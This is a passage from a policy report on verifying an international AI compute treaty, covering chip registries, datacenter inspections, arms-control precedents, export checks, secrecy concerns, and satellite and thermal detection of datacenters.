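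Investigating each gap would take far less work. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* proposes a second measurement to rule out false detections of warheads. For a missing chip, the second step would be to ask the owner for a repair record, a receipt or the broken chip. If this evidence explained 99% of the innocent gaps, about 100 would remain unexplained among the 10 million entries. A sample of 6,000 would have only a 6% chance of including any of those, and would still have a 95% chance of exposing the diversion. The explanation would have to rest on records made before the sample was chosen, since a cheat could write new ones afterwards.

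Some gaps will remain unexplained, so the treaty would need a limit on how much compute can be unaccounted for. The limit should be a fixed amount, well below the significant quantity, rather than a percentage, because even 0.1% of 55 million H100e is 55,000 H100e. It should also apply to the total over several years. Otherwise, a state could divert 1,000 chips a year without exceeding the limit and have 5,000 after five years.

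Inspectors should also consider whether the chips they can't account for are concentrated at one owner or site. Shavit suggests an investigation whenever one owner reports losing a large number of chips. Forty chips unaccounted for across forty companies could easily be the result of bad bookkeeping, but forty at the same datacenter would justify checking every chip in the building.

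## What would inspectors do on site, and what would they learn?

Once the two sides have drawn a sample from the registry, inspectors have to go and look at the chips. This needs no new technology, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, though it takes a lot of labour. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), the blogger David (in Somerville) thinks that if governments agreed to pause AI training today, they would probably have to shut datacenters down and rely on means such as inspectors and satellites, because tools for checking running chips aren't ready.

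### A visit to a declared datacenter

Suppose a state has declared the cluster of 50,000 chips from the earlier examples. In Nvidia's standard racks of 72, they fill 695 racks. The state could cheat by keeping some of these chips elsewhere or by running extra ones in the same building. An extra 5,000 chips would fill 70 racks, each weighing about 1.4 tonnes. If a crew needs three hours to drain, disconnect and load a rack, ten crews could remove all 70 in 21 hours, so a day's notice would give the state enough time to hide them.

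New START dealt with this problem by letting inspectors announce a visit before they named the site. The inspecting side gave at least 32 hours' notice that a team was coming to the country. The team named the base only after landing, and the host then had to stop moving missiles in or out within an hour. A chip treaty could copy this procedure and have satellites or cameras watch the exits until the team arrived at the site.

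At the datacenter, the operator would hand over a current map of the racks that showed which were empty or under repair. Inspectors would compare the building with its plans, measure the rooms, and trace the power cables and cooling pipes. Five pairs of inspectors, each pair spending a minute on a rack, could count all 695 racks in under two and a half hours.

A rack may hold fake chips, or fewer chips than its label lists, so inspectors would also examine a random sample of chips. If a tenth of the 50,000 chips were missing, 29 checks would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Most of these checks would be electronic. An inspector would connect a trusted device to the rack, send each selected chip a challenge and compare the chip's signature with the registry. Reading the printed markings takes longer, because a metal cooling plate covers each processor. The chips sit in trays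 of four, and if opening and reassembling a tray took two hours, five two-person teams could examine 30 trays in 12 hours. The operator's technicians would probably handle the hardware, since a damaged tray could start a dispute.

While a tray is open, inspectors can check for tampering. They could compare the circuit board with photographs and X-rays of a reference board, looking for missing memory or added parts. They could also time the chip on a calculation of 10¹⁶ operations. An H100 would take 10 seconds at full rated speed and about 25 at 40% utilisation, but a dummy containing a small computer that managed 10¹³ operations per second would take 17 minutes. Inspectors would have to disconnect the tray from the network first, or a dummy could pass the calculation to a real chip elsewhere.

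A state could still defeat this kind of examination with careful enough engineering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also describes a much more demanding audit, with short-notice visits, destructive tests of sampled hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. It cites the researchers who defined that level of audit, who judge it "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

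### Cameras and gates

After two or three days, the inspectors could say how many chips the building probably held during their visit, but not whether the chips would still be there a week later. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest adding cameras and perimeter controls if routine visits are too infrequent to detect chips being moved.

The best-known precedent is the missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia. The 1987 INF Treaty banned the SS-20, a medium-range missile, but the factory went on making a permitted missile with a similar first stage. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) recounts how thirty American inspectors lived beside the factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. START, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, kept the Americans at Votkinsk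 until 2009. *If you can't trust, then verify* describes how the Americans X-rayed any container large enough to hold a banned missile.

A bare AI chip fits in a coat pocket, unlike a missile, which needs a railway wagon, so the gate of a datacenter would need bag searches and scanners, as a gold refinery does. Some chips would also leave legitimately every day. At the failure rate assumed earlier, the 50,000-chip cluster discards about 19 dead chips a day. If the operator slipped out one working chip with each dead one, it would have 5,000 working chips in about nine months. To prevent this, inspectors or their equipment would have to check every chip that left. They would have to watch deliveries just as closely, since undeclared chips could arrive with the spare parts.

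Keeping resident inspectors at every datacenter would take a large staff. Thirty people at each of the 99 datacenters in Epoch AI's survey would come to nearly 3,000, more than ten times the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. Occasional visits would take far fewer people. If ten inspectors spent a week at each site twice a year, that would add up to 1,980 weeks of work, or about 43 full-time staff.

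Inspectors would have to rely mostly on cameras between visits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes tamper-proof cameras and continuous verification at declared clusters, and notes that the IAEA increasingly uses round-the-clock surveillance. It also compares this to American slaughterhouses, which may not operate without a government inspector present. Cameras aimed at doors and loading bays would record what went in and out without showing how the operator had wired its racks.

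A camera is useful only while the host leaves it running. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 IAEA cameras, some of them from workshops that made centrifuge parts. The agency later reported that it had lost track of how many centrifuges Iran had produced, and putting the cameras back would not have recovered the missing months of footage. If recording stopped at a datacenter, inspectors could recount the chips later, but they would have no record of any that had arrived and left during the gap.

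### Hidden rooms

An operator could keep undeclared racks behind a false wall. Seventy racks and the aisles between them would need about 200 square metres, which is easy to overlook in a very large building. The services are harder to hide. At 100 kilowatts a rack, the room would need 7 megawatts of power and enough water to carry away the same amount of heat. If the water warmed by 10°C, the flow would be

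7,000,000 / (4,186 × 10) ≈ 167 litres per second

where 4,186 joules is the energy that warms a litre of water by one degree. At 2.5 metres per second, that takes a pipe about 30 centimetres across. Inspectors would have a good chance of spotting such a pipe during construction, but a poor one after builders had buried it in concrete.

Baker and colleagues therefore suggest checking a datacenter's design during construction. Nuclear inspectors already do this. States that accept the IAEA's current rules must send it design information as soon as they decide to build a nuclear plant, and inspectors then visit during construction to compare the building with the drawings. At a datacenter, inspectors would photograph the foundations, cable ducts and pipes before walls covered them, and keep the photographs for later visits.

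Most of today's datacenters were built without any such check. Inspectors there would have to compare the building's inside and outside dimensions, scan suspicious walls, and meter the incoming power. An unexplained 7 megawatts would stand out at a site that used 80 megawatts, but at a one-gigawatt site it would be only 0.7% of the load, which could fall within the meters' margin of error.

### Sending the chips out instead

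If a government didn't want foreign inspectors in its server halls, it could send the sampled chips to a laboratory on neutral ground. The laboratory's staff could use better instruments than a visiting team could carry, and they would see nothing of the building. Sending away 300 of a cluster's 50,000 chips for a week would reduce its annual capacity by only about 0.01%. High-bandwidth memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so the chips would not carry the model's weights, though the operator would have to check any permanent storage on the same board.

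Testing a chip in a laboratory wouldn't show where the host had brought it from, but a delivery deadline would help. Inspectors could set up the laboratory at the datacenter's gate, name a serial number and require the chip within 30 minutes. The host could bring it from another building nearby, but not from another province. Inspectors would get good evidence of the chip's location without entering the halls. They would not learn whether the same building held undeclared chips, which only a search or a power measurement could reveal.

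### What arms control inspectors have done

The main regimes differ in who inspects, how much warning the host gets and how often inspections happen.

| Regime | Inspectors | Short-notice visits | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty (1987) | The other party | 16 hours | 20 short-notice visits a year at first, plus 30 people at a factory gate |
| New START (2010) | The other party | 32 hours | Up to 18 visits a year; 328 in total |
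| IAEA safeguards | International agency | 24 hours, or 2 hours at a site inspectors are already visiting | About 3,000 verification activities a year at over 1,300 facilities |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspections | International agency | 12 hours | Never requested |

At a missile base, New START inspectors were briefed on how many missiles and warheads were there, checked missiles' identification numbers, and counted the warheads on one missile of their choice. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, the United States and Russia lost their last binding arrangement for transparency about strategic nuclear weapons, as Rakotoarimanga notes in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* (2026).

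The IAEA makes routine inspections of declared nuclear material and can ask for a special inspection when routine ones aren't enough. In 1993 it asked to see two undeclared sites in North Korea. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The request exposed North Korea but didn't get inspectors into the sites. Many states have since accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access at short notice.

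Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. But the host can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them past the site's perimeter. Inspectors can swab for traces of a chemical, which may survive the delay. Chips leave no residue, so an operator could use the four and a half days to pull undeclared chips out of their racks and hide them around the site. Inspectors might find a suspicious room full of pipes and empty racks, but they couldn't tell from it how many chips had been there.

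No member has ever used the right to a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think states hold back when the suspected violator has a powerful protector. They propose that unusual patterns in compute data should trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. These triggers would need to be set carefully, since a faulty meter could send inspectors into a sensitive building. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, argue that the strength of a regime depends on how much access inspectors get, not just on whether it has inspections.

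Andersson Sundén and colleagues also looked at 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases, while multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution in 47% of cases. If only the United States and China signed an agreement, they would therefore probably inspect each other, as under New START, rather than rely on an agency like the IAEA. If many countries joined, an independent agency would be easier to run, and governments would find it harder to dismiss its findings as political.

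Chips are in some ways easier to verify than the things these inspectors counted. They come in whole numbers and can carry identities that are hard to copy, whereas plutonium has to be measured. A large plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel can separate 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, so a 1% measurement error is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Chips are also expensive, and most of the compute is in a modest number of buildings. But they are small, there are tens of millions of them, and they break all the time. Their owners are mostly private companies that worry about rivals, whereas the missiles belonged to the governments that signed the treaties.

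The agency could also struggle to hire inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the IAEA and the chemical weapons agency at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. This gap would be a serious problem if the agency had to judge whether a model was dangerous, but counting chips mostly takes technicians who know servers, and they earn far less than senior AI engineers.

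### American end-use checks

No government is publicly known to have opened its AI datacenters to a rival's inspectors. The closest current practice is the end-use check, in which an American official visits a foreign buyer to see whether exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. BIS, the export control bureau, reported more than 1,500 checks in fiscal year 2023. These covered all controlled products, including aircraft parts and machine tools, so the number involving AI chips was much smaller. BIS had only about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad, and according to a 2023 CNAS report, one of them covered all of south-east Asia and Australia.

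Avellar and Grunewald recommend reserving in-person visits for high-risk exports because the visits take so much labour. Video inspections are cheaper, but a dishonest owner could stage them or generate the footage with AI. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest that accredited private auditors could do some of the work, but no accreditation system exists yet. Delay-based location checks can help decide where to send people, though they are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

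The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, shows that a visit may not establish how many chips a company has. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* puts its purchases of Nvidia hardware since 2023 at $4.6–4.8 billion. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). In November 2026 the company said it had cooperated with American inspections and hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, as CNA reported in *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The need for a census suggests that the earlier inspections had not produced a full count, even though the company's chips were worth billions of dollars and investigators already suspected it. Any count the company pays for will need independent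 confirmation.

Smuggling has continued despite the checks. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that a Chinese national was charged over 917 allegedly smuggled servers. If each server held eight chips, as is common, the case involved more than 7,000 chips.

The United States can at least punish a refusal to allow inspections. Chinese authorities used to delay American checks for long periods. In October 2022 BIS began to restrict exports to any company it could not visit within 60 days, and to tighten the restrictions after another 60. China then started allowing more visits. The US government's leverage has recently grown. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since 19 November, exporters have generally needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil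 or Thailand, and BIS can make inspections a condition of a licence. Treaty inspectors would not have this leverage over a country that made its own chips.

### The risk of showing too much

An inspector who walks through a datacenter to count racks also sees where the transformers and backup generators are, how the operator connects its chips, and how much space is left for expansion. Some of this information would be valuable to a competitor or to an air force planning a strike on the site.

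The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman used this problem to explain why arms control is so rare. Each side needs enough access to see that the other is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that an enemy could exploit in a war. If the inspecting side needs more access than the host can safely allow, the two can't reach an agreement, even if both would prefer the limits to an arms race. The host's fear is reasonable, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government.

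*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that tools which improve monitoring can make agreements harder if they also improve espionage. For example, a power meter on each rack would help inspectors find undeclared chips, but its readings could also show when a company was training a new model.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins with a dispute over how much access is enough. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted seven on-site inspections a year. Khrushchev offered three. The two sides also disagreed about procedures, and the treaty they signed later that year didn't cover underground tests.

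Daley argues that in choosing a number of inspections, each government was deciding how much uncertainty it could live with. Neither number came from a technical calculation. If one of 100 ambiguous tremors in a year had been a secret test, three randomly chosen inspections would have had a 3% chance of finding it, and seven a 7% chance. Inspecting the most suspicious tremors would have improved the odds, but seismology alone couldn't show that seven inspections were enough and three were not.

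Daley applies this to an imagined agreement in which the United States and China must declare any AI training run above a set size. To check compliance, inspectors might want data on chip inventories, network traffic and how busy the chips were. They could also use this data to learn how fast a country can mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. The host country would therefore restrict the data, leaving the inspecting country less certain that the host was complying. Opponents of the agreement in the inspecting country could then call it unverifiable and demand more access, which would make the host more worried about spying. AI speeds up this cycle because it can extract more secrets from the same data.

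Counting chips raises this problem less than checking their use does, because inspectors don't need to see models, code or network traffic. But under a cap on compute, inspectors have to establish the size of a country's chip stock, which is also a measure of the country's strength in AI. A government that wants to keep that number secret can't accept a cap that others can verify.

### Ways to show less

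The Chemical Weapons Convention protects secrets through managed access, which lets the host limit what inspectors see as long as it makes every reasonable effort to show it is complying. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of opening all of them. Most of these measures would suit a datacenter. The operator could cover customers' names and the cabling between racks, and clear customers' data from any tray before inspectors opened it.

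New START let the host cover even the warheads on nuclear missiles before inspectors looked, as long as the inspectors could still count them. Covers are riskier with chips, because a fake chip under a cover looks like a real one. Inspectors would need the right to have a few randomly chosen chips uncovered, or at least to send each covered chip a challenge and time its calculations.

The inspecting side can also agree to take away less information. Under the START treaties, the host's escorts took photographs at the inspectors' request, so both sides knew what the pictures showed. A device for reading chips could go further and display only "match" or "no match". Daley calls for "filterability", meaning the host should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Nobody has shown that a whole inspection regime can achieve this against a state's intelligence services. Even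 a narrow answer can reveal more when an analyst combines it with satellite images, job advertisements and years of earlier answers.

The host may fear that such a device contains a hidden transmitter, and the inspecting side may fear that the host has rigged it to display "match". To address both fears, the two sides can design it together, build 20 copies, and each take home five at random to dismantle. Each side would then have five chances to find a hidden flaw shared by every copy. If only one copy had been altered, there would be a 50% chance that one side or the other dismantled it.

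Joint technical work has a good record. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, and two years later both countries ratified a treaty limiting the size of underground tests. The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades testing ideas that became part of the monitoring system for the 1996 test ban treaty. Daley thinks AI verification needs much shorter testing cycles, beginning with national or unofficial exercises. An exercise could start with as little as an empty server hall and a few hundred old chips.

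### Military and intelligence sites

These methods will be hardest to use at datacenters that serve armed forces and intelligence agencies. A commercial operator mainly fears losing money, but an intelligence agency might fear that an inspector would plant a listening device or learn what the agency can decrypt. Remote location checks also won't work at any of these sites that are offline.

Governments have accepted inspections at very sensitive places before. Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But a missile base contained a small number of large objects that both sides already understood, and inspectors didn't need to go near the computers. Inspectors at a military datacenter would have to, because they would be there to count them.

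Exempting military sites entirely would leave a large loophole. The nuclear regime has a similar one, because a state may withdraw nuclear material from IAEA inspection to fuel submarines. No state has yet done so, but Australia and Brazil both plan to have nuclear-powered submarines, and the IAEA has been working out with them how it could still account for the fuel. A treaty on chips could limit the number at closed sites, but a limit high enough for one state's military might be too high for other states. For example, with 20,000 H100s, a state could reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 144 days.

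Gate monitoring may be the best compromise. At a new military datacenter, inspectors could stay outside the fence, count the chips as they arrived and check the dead ones that came out. They would then know how many were inside. This would work only if every delivery passed through the gate and the inspectors were there before the first chip arrived. At an existing site, they would first need to count the chips already inside. The host could bring those chips out in batches for inspection at the gate, which would be slow and disruptive but would keep the inspectors out of the building.

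### How much certainty to ask for

A negotiator can always imagine a way to cheat that the proposed inspections would miss. Technicians might carry chips out in lunchboxes, or a hidden tunnel might connect the datacenter to the basement next door. *Trust, but P(verify)*, by Panda and James McKeon (2026), advises designers of AI verification not to plan around the worst case. Governments will always be tempted to do so, because AI has frightening scenarios they can't rule out, just as American strategists could never rule out a Soviet first strike. But uncertainty about a rival's abilities can push governments into costly responses. The paper adds that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has.

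Paul Nitze, an American arms control negotiator, offered a workable standard when the US Senate was considering the INF Treaty. He considered verification effective if it would detect any militarily significant violation in time for the United States to respond and deny the other side the benefit. By that standard, inspectors at a datacenter needn't catch every chip smuggled out. A technician who took out ten chips a day unnoticed would need 500 working days to collect 5,000, and regular recounts would expose the loss long before then.

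The advice is harder to follow for AI than it was for missiles. A few extra missiles made little difference when each side had thousands, and their effects were well known. The number of chips that matters is uncertain and falling. If better algorithms cut it from 5,000 to 50, smuggling chips in lunchboxes for five days would be enough. The parties would do well to write down the size of violation that inspectors must be able to catch, and to review it every year. Opponents could then dispute that size, but they would find it harder to reject the inspections over every imaginable trick.

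## What can satellites and heat sensors show?

Inspectors need to know which sites to visit, including any that the host state did not declare. Wasil and colleagues note that the IAEA routinely uses satellite images to check what states report about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. The same approach could work for large datacenters because their cooling and power equipment is mostly outdoors.

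### What gives a datacenter away

From above, the main hall of a datacenter looks much like a warehouse, with a large footprint and a flat, pale roof. The machinery around it is more distinctive. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the organisation compiles its survey of AI datacenters, relies on a combination of three features: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. A building of the same size with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' May 2026 study, *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

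The table combines advice from both sources. Resolution here means the width of ground that one pixel covers.

| Feature | Appearance from above | Resolution needed | Possible confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land clearing, new roads and roofs | Large changes between two dates | 10 metres | Any big construction project |
| Backup generators | Thin boxes without fans, in rows beside the hall | 50 cm | Storage containers |
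| Substation | Grey yard with transformers and steel frames | 50 cm | A neighbour's substation; in China and the UAE, it may be indoors |
| Cooling towers | Blocks with a few large round fans | 50 cm | Other cooling equipment with big fans |
| Air-cooled chillers | Long boxes with a grid of small fans | 30 cm or finer | Air conditioning on ordinary buildings |

Spotting chillers takes sharper images than spotting cooling towers because chillers have smaller fans. A cooling tower's fan can be 5.5 metres across, which is 11 pixels at a resolution of 50 cm. A fan one metre across would be two pixels wide.

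These clues get weaker as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100s produce about 10 megawatts of heat, enough to justify cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The building might cover only 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on a building that small would stand out. A site with 1,000 H100s would probably use air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 H100s would fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Consistent with this pattern, an automatic classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 recognised every datacenter above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. A cluster of 5,000 H100s would fall below the size at which the classifier worked. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that this is a single study and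 that intelligence agencies may do better.

Datacenters are easiest to spot during construction, when a large area of ground changes within months. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), builders usually clear the site, mark out the halls, lay foundations, put up a steel frame, and add the roof and walls. They then install cooling and power equipment, and finally run tests. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, with 10-metre pixels, can show the clearing and the roofs. Sharper images taken before the roof goes on may also show where the rows of racks will stand, which gives analysts a rough idea of the hall's capacity.

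Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* follows one site in Nebraska through these stages. Land clearing began in November 2021. Builders had started the roof of the third building by March 2025, its generators were in place by October, and it looked nearly complete in May 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the building began running at the end of June, about 20 months after work on its foundations started. Anyone watching would have had well over a year's notice. Some projects move faster. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power.

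### From cooling fans to chips

Cooling equipment also gives a rough measure of a site's size, because it has to remove nearly all the heat the chips produce. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain says the team focuses on cooling because they often have little other information about a site's power.

The researchers first identify the type of cooling, then count the units and measure their fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, estimates how much heat each unit can remove. The researchers then calculate

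IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies, which the cooling system also has to remove.

One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model puts their total capacity at 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 megawatts per tower. A permit document provides a check, because it gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's standard conversion, every 3 gallons per minute can carry away 4,396 watts:

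144,480 / 3 × 4,396 ≈ 211.7 million watts

The two figures differ by less than 1%. But an accurate figure for cooling doesn't show how much power the computers use. For a Google site, Epoch AI normally assumes that total power is at most 1.2 times IT power. Dividing 210.5 megawatts by 1.2 gives an IT power of at least 175 megawatts, yet Epoch AI puts the IT power of each Omaha building at only 79 megawatts. Google may have installed spare towers or left room for hotter chips later. A treaty inspector who relied on the towers alone would have overestimated the building's IT power by more than a factor of two.

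The next step is to convert IT power to a number of chips. Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip, and Epoch AI adds 14% for networking and other computing equipment. A site with 100 megawatts of IT power could therefore run

100,000,000 / (1,275 × 1.14) ≈ 69,000 H100s

Epoch AI judges that its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For this site, the 80% range is 49,000 to 96,000 H100s. If a state declared 69,000 chips there and kept another 5,000 undeclared in the same building, the images would be consistent with either total. On the same assumptions, a 5,000-chip cluster would fit within the margin of error at any site with more than about 12,500 H100s, or 18 megawatts.

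Even a total across many sites could be off by a large number of chips. If the 99 datacenters in Epoch AI's survey were all the same size and their errors were independent, the errors would partly cancel, leaving the total off by about 3%. But the sites' combined 15.7 gigawatts could power nearly 11 million H100s, so a 3% error is about 300,000 chips. Errors that affected every site in the same direction wouldn't cancel.

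The type of chip adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI assigns each building at Omaha the same 79 megawatts, but estimates that the first holds 40,000 H100e and the third 111,000, because the third has newer chips. A fifth building, planned for 2028, could hold about 400,000. An analyst who knew the power exactly but not the chips could be wrong by a factor of ten. Epoch AI usually infers the chips from the owner and the date. Under a treaty, the owner would declare them, and inspectors could check a sample.

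Images are much better at revealing growth. Analysts can see that a site has seven more chillers than last year without knowing each one's exact capacity. If each chiller removes about a megawatt of heat, seven could cool roughly another 5,000 H100s. But a site with as much spare cooling as Omaha appears to have could add those chips without any change outside.

### How the model goes wrong

Epoch AI tested its cooling model against sites where it had other evidence, such as the number of chips. The predictions fell between 77% and 118% of the reference values. But the researchers had tuned the model using the same data, so it could easily do worse at new sites. Product specifications suggest that true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment.

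The largest known mistake was at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, where the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, and the model estimated the site's power use at 1.5 gigawatts. They caught the error because the building was too small to use that much power. A similar mistake that overestimated a site's power use by only 50% might have gone unnoticed.

The model can't handle Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside even though Amazon wasn't trying to hide anything. Each building can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power, but many such buildings already exist.

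Combining sources reduces these errors. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of each building's total power use, including cooling. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and the researchers settled on 147. Several came from company statements and other documents, which might not be available or trustworthy in a country that wanted to cheat.

### What 46% coverage means

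Epoch AI estimates that on 3 December 2026 its survey covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because the world total is an estimate based on chip sales. Coverage has grown quickly since November 2025, when the survey began with 13 sites, all in the United States, that held about 15% of the world's compute. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* listed 75 sites across three continents in August 2026.

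Satellites may still be able to see the other 54%, because a small research team chose which sites to look for and concentrated on large ones that began operating in 2024 or later. The team works from public sources and buys images one site at a time. A government could search whole provinces with its own satellites, and use intercepted messages or informants to decide where to look more closely.

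Even commercial images would be affordable for a large government. FAS puts prices at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Imaging all 9.6 million square kilometres of China once would cost about $144 million at $15 per square kilometre and $2.9 billion at $300. The higher figure is expensive, but less than the cost of one of Google's buildings in Omaha. The buyer would also have to retake some images because of clouds.

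Analysts would then have to examine all the images. Epoch AI did this on a small scale in Madison County, Mississippi. After reading that Amazon was building datacenters there, its researchers scanned images of the county, found freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. The county covers about 1,900 square kilometres, and China is about 5,000 times as large. If an analyst needed one day for each area of that size, 25 analysts would need 200 working days to search all of China. Software could reduce the work, but FAS considers automatic detection mainly conceptual for now. It also doubts that analysts can reliably find even very large datacenters without knowing where to look.

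The 46% could also make the search look easier than it would be under a treaty. American companies announce their projects, local newspapers write about them, and county offices publish the permits. Epoch AI found many of its sites through such documents and used images to confirm them. An inspecting party would have far fewer leads in a country where the government controlled the press and the permits, even if it didn't try to hide the buildings.

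### Ajman and Memphis

The FAS study tested what images add at two sites whose locations were already public. Its author had helped Epoch AI analyse images, so the study isn't a fully independent check of Epoch AI's methods.

The first site was a datacenter in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the developer Khazna planned 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. Khazna announced in October 2024 that work had begun, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before confirms this. In April 2025 it announced that the steel structures were complete. However, an image from 18 days earlier shows that builders hadn't finished the foundations, and later images suggest that the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna might have meant something else by "steel structures". The schedule also slipped, from a start in the third quarter of 2025 to completion of the first phase in December 2026.

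A treaty body could use the same comparison to check whether a state had stopped work on a site, or whether a building the state described as unfinished was nearly ready for chips. Neither check requires an estimate of computing power, so the errors in the cooling model don't matter.

The second site was xAI's first Colossus datacenter in Memphis, Tennessee, which has about 200,000 GPUs. According to FAS, permits in 2024 allowed 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones. Local authorities approved 15 permanent turbines in July, and a satellite image from October shows 12. FAS thinks satellite images could also have revealed the original excess. That matters for a treaty because satellites can still pass over a state that bars foreign aeroplanes from its airspace.

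Power was harder to estimate. The local utility had published the capacities of two of the site's substations, 8 and 150 megawatts. A third looked about the same size as the larger one, so FAS inferred that it could also supply about 150 megawatts. This agreed with the utility's plan to bring the site's total supply to 300 megawatts. Epoch AI's calculations from the cooling equipment gave a wide range, roughly 200 to 500 megawatts, which includes the right answer.

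FAS argues that satellite images can verify construction and support broad estimates of a site's capacity, though it accepts that the images can't show chips. It presents its results partly as a reply to the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to FAS, they said the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are all hard to determine from above.

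Epoch AI's results suggest that Heim and Pilz were too pessimistic about power, since analysts can often estimate a site's capacity fairly well, but were right to doubt that chips can be counted this way. Images could therefore provide strong evidence about compliance with a ban on new datacenters above 100 megawatts, but under a cap on the number of chips, they could at best show that a declaration was badly wrong.

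### Where the heat goes

Ordinary images can show that a datacenter looks finished, but not when its chips start running. Epoch AI dated the opening of Omaha's first building partly by assuming it opened six months after its roof was complete. Heat could provide more direct evidence. A site drawing 100 megawatts gives off about as much heat as 50,000 two-kilowatt room heaters. Wasil and colleagues thought in 2024 that infrared imaging was particularly promising for finding concealed datacenters.

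A thermal satellite doesn't measure this heat directly, however. It measures infrared light from roofs, machinery and the ground, from which analysts calculate how hot those surfaces are. Most of a datacenter's heat leaves in warm air or water vapour. Suppose a 100-megawatt site has a roof of 20,000 square metres that is 10°C warmer than its surroundings. At ordinary temperatures, each square metre radiates about 6 extra watts for every degree, so the roof as a whole radiates

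20,000 × 10 × 6 = 1.2 million watts

That is only about 1% of the site's heat. Analysts would have to infer the rest.

Resolution is another limit, because a large pixel averages a hot roof with the cooler land around it. Landsat 8, an American satellite, has thermal pixels 100 metres wide, according to *The use of spectral indices in environmental monitoring of smouldering coal-waste dumps* (2026). MODIS, an older NASA sensor, has pixels about a kilometre wide. The British company SatVu offers images with 3.5-metre pixels. The table shows how a 2,000-square-metre roof, the size Koopmanschap and Barten give for a 10-megawatt site, would appear in each sensor's images if it were 10°C warmer than the land around it.

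| Sensor | Pixel width | Warming of a pixel over the roof | How often it can look |
|---|---|---|---|
| MODIS | 1 km | 0.02°C | Daily |
| Landsat 8 | 100 m | 2°C | Every 16 days |
| SatVu's HotSat-2 | 3.5 m | 10°C | When scheduled, with one satellite in orbit |

SatVu's HotSat-2 went into orbit on 30 March 2026. DataCentreNews UK reports that SatVu's planned constellation could image a place up to 20 times a day, but a single satellite can do so far less often. Each HotSat image covers 16 square kilometres, so covering China once would take 600,000 images. SatVu's satellites are therefore better suited to checking known or suspected sites than to searching a country.

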